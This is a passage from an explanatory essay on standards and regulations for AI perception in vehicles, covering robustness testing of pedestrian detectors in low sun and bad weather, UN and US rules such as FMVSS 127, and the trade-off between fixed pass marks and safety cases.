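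ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, deals with the neural network itself. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. The developer turns the hazard into requirements for the network and its data. A safety analysis of the dataset could reveal, for instance, that only a few dozen training images show a pedestrian against a low sun. The document gives guidance on designing metrics and thresholds, but the developer still has to choose and justify the threshold, as Hawkins did with 95% for stop signs.

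The ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is not specific to cars, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which include the solver proofs for haze. Part 3 deals with statistical tests. A draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), distinguishes robustness to unusual conditions inside the intended domain from robustness to conditions outside it. Glare belongs to the first kind if the ODD includes low sun. The developer must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. Low sun with a dirty windscreen is one such combination, because the dirt scatters the light across the image.

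The draft also describes test sets of paired inputs that differ only in the condition being tested, such as a photograph with and without artificial glare.

All this evidence goes into the safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps a developer build the part of this argument about the network, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. For example, a developer might claim that the car avoids pedestrians when driving towards low sun. A robustness score would support only the part of that claim about the detector. The developer would also need braking tests and evidence that the car detects when glare has blinded its camera.

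### Who chooses the figures

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a company might fill in the missing figures. Their example is a hands-off driving function designed only for motorways. A perception module detects whether the car is on a motorway. If it misclassifies a nearby road as the motorway, the car offers the driver the function where it is unsafe.

The ISO 26262 analysis rates this hazard as QM because the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is safe. The SOTIF analysis assigns the same severity and controllability, but because neither is zero, ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that developers often treat QM components as irrelevant to safety. A company that treated this module that way might never test whether it works in fog.

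Their robustness requirement is that the module must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when images are noisy or blurred, in light to moderate rain or fog, or when the GPS position is off by 5 metres. They also require at least 99% of its decisions to be correct in normal day and night driving, with no more than one wrong decision in ten hours.

Abbaspour and colleagues use these figures to illustrate a method and don't derive them from a level of risk. They also don't define "light to moderate" fog, which could mean a visibility of 165 metres or 50 metres, depending on which scale the developer uses. The two limits on wrong decisions are far apart. At the required minimum of five confidence updates a second, the module makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours. A limit of 99% would permit 1,800 wrong decisions in that time, while the other limit permits one.

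They do describe how to connect the figures to risk. The developer estimates from tests how often the module's errors would lead to an undesired event, compares this with a target such as one event per million kilometres, and tightens the requirements until the system meets it. At 100 km/h, one wrong decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the system would meet that target only if no more than one in 1,000 wrong decisions led to an undesired event. Whether that is realistic depends on how often drivers would notice the mistake.

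The ISO/IEC draft requires the developer to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. A network then counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. But a developer who starts without a threshold may define one during development, after measuring a baseline. If the detector at that stage finds 8% fewer pedestrians in low sun, the developer could set the threshold at 10% and pass. The draft does require a documented justification, but an assessor who reads only the final report might not notice that the threshold was set after the measurement.

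Some measures in the draft don't use correct answers. One treats low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. A detector that confidently predicted an empty road whenever the sun was low would score well on this measure, even if pedestrians were present. A safety case would also need a score based on labelled pedestrians.

### Which rules bind carmakers

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Many vehicle laws begin at a UN forum in Geneva. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the forum's 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Members of its 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, develop global technical regulations, and each country decides whether and how to adopt them in its own law.

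UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and similar roads but can require the driver to take over. Unusually, it sets a minimum detection distance. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, and testers check the declared value. In the first example, a car needed 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down. The regulation doesn't specify how dense the fog or how low the sun must be before the car has to react.

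UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible, so a detector's failure in glare isn't automatically a breach. According to a Council of the EU paper, the forum had listed both regulations for possible amendment in June 2026.

At the same meeting, the forum adopted two new regulations on automated driving systems, one under each treaty. The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) expected entry into force in roughly a month, which was too early for this regulation.

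The new rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor its cars after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, finds only qualitative requirements for driving performance. For example, the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, and its behaviour must not cause a collision. The manufacturer must describe the weather and lighting in the ODD, but the draft sets no detection distance or failure rate for those conditions. According to UN News, the overall standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

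The European Union's implementing regulation for fully automated vehicles includes a duty to recognise the boundaries of the ODD. The EU's AI Act largely exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, without giving a figure.

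The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems when Sidley reviewed the law in March 2026. In July, NHTSA invited comments on topics for new guidance, which would not bind manufacturers as a safety standard does. The topics include safety cases, driving competencies and testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

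China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft. In January, China's representative described it as having additional and more detailed provisions, according to UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If those provisions include fixed tests in bad light or weather, a manufacturer might have to meet a numerical limit in China for performance that it can justify elsewhere through its safety case.

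### Night-time braking in the United States

US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, issued in 2024, is the clearest example of a fixed pass mark for detecting pedestrians in poor light. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), its main requirements are that new cars avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

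The standard defines darkness as no more than 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon. It does not allow daylight tests while the car is driving towards or away from the sun if the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel, which is the condition in the earlier example. It also rules out testing in rain, snow or fog. These limits make results repeatable, but a car that never detects pedestrians in low sun could still pass.

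A few successful runs are also weak evidence of how often a car fails. If a car avoids the dummy ten times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would hit the dummy in fewer than 26% of such runs. This bound applies only to track runs with the same dummy and light, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who look or move differently.

FMVSS 127 also requires the system to detect malfunctions, including loss of performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and to warn the driver when it can no longer meet the standard. Mud on the camera falls under this requirement, but glare doesn't obviously count as an obstruction.

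On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, but the 2029 date applies until NHTSA issues a final rule. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication. It would also add procedures to check that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver.

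NHTSA attributes the delay to problems at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. AAA's 2025 track tests also found uneven performance at night. NHTSA argues that requiring technology that doesn't yet meet the standard would be premature, and it is collecting data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The concern about unexpected braking is reasonable because a system tuned to brake for faint shapes at night may also brake for shadows.

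Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that manufacturers originally had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But that figure doesn't show whether those systems work in the dark, as NHTSA's tests require. The group's stronger point is that the Department of Transportation is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

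The insurers' research institute, IIHS, had already objected to the original timetable. Its president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked NHTSA to include darkness because existing systems performed poorly in it. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

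### Tests that change the weather or the clothes

Motoring and insurance organisations can test conditions that the law leaves out. In 2021, AAA simulated moderate to heavy rain by spraying water onto the windscreens of moving cars. The cars hit a stationary vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and in 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance crossed the lane markings in 69% of runs.

The cars were 2020 models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The method also reproduced only the distortion caused by water on the glass. The road stayed dry and the air stayed clear, so the surface produced no reflections and distant objects kept their contrast. Real rain could therefore have been harder for the same cars.

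In the IIHS clothing test of 2025, two of the three cars did not slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. A standard that specified a single, ordinary outfit could miss this weakness. Adding the strips to the official test would reveal it, but nobody can list every outfit, and manufacturers might optimise their systems for the outfits on the list.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added robustness conditions to its tests for 2026, so a car's rating depends less on one fixed version of each scenario. Euro NCAP can revise its tests without a change in the law. But a car with a poor rating can still be legal to sell, so the tests have an effect only if buyers or manufacturers care about the ratings.

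### A fixed limit or a safety case

The UN's negotiators deliberately chose safety cases over fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This has clear advantages for an open-ended problem, because a manufacturer has to look for the hazards of its own design, including ones that no regulator has thought of. Low sun would be an obvious hazard for a camera-only car, while a car with radar might have a different weak point.

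Safety cases also suit software that changes. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning a network changes its weights, so earlier proofs or validation results no longer apply. They don't expect formal proofs for complex driving networks yet and argue for continuous checks based on data. A one-off test before sale would not detect a later update that improved vision at night but worsened it in glare. A manufacturer required to revise its safety case could detect the problem if it repeated the glare tests after each update.

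In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, welcomes UN rules that don't depend on a particular technology. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have created extra work for developers. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, is more cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the federation's advocacy director describes the rules as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

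The main objection to a safety case is that it lets the developer choose the pass mark. This can happen even when the system is compared with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance for the UN rules, under which manufacturers would explain how they define a "competent and careful" driver. The guidance does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

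Suppose that average drivers hit the pedestrian in one of 10,000 encounters in low sun, and especially careful drivers in one of 50,000. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters has half the failure rate of average drivers but 2.5 times that of careful drivers. One manufacturer could approve it by comparing it with average drivers, and another could reject it by comparing it with careful ones, both with a documented argument. The guidance requires that data about drivers be suitably selected and interpreted, so an assessor could reject a convenient choice, but only with the expertise and authority to do so.

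This makes the objection more serious in some countries than in others. In Europe, an approval authority examines the evidence before a car goes on sale and can demand more tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal rule required Tesla to prove in advance how far its system could see in glare. NHTSA requested those distances only after crashes led to an investigation.

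Fixed limits have a different weakness: they depend on a sound test, and even a simple test can contain mistakes. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA had to correct an error in the FMVSS 127 scenario with a partly hidden pedestrian. A limit that manufacturers can't meet on time can also lead to a delay. But the dispute over FMVSS 127 also shows the benefit of a published limit. Because the rule defines what counts as success, everyone can see that cars still have trouble in the dark. If each manufacturer had set its own night-time threshold, all of them might have passed.

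Regulators can combine fixed requirements with general duties. UN Regulation 157 sets a fixed detection distance and a general duty to compensate when conditions shorten it. A rule for low sun could similarly fix the angles of the sun, the distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian and the share of pedestrians it may miss, and leave the choice of sensors and training methods to the manufacturer. The safety case would cover conditions that the rule didn't list.

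ISO 21448 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can measure how often a car misses a pedestrian in low sun, but under this definition, deciding how many misses are acceptable is not a purely technical matter.
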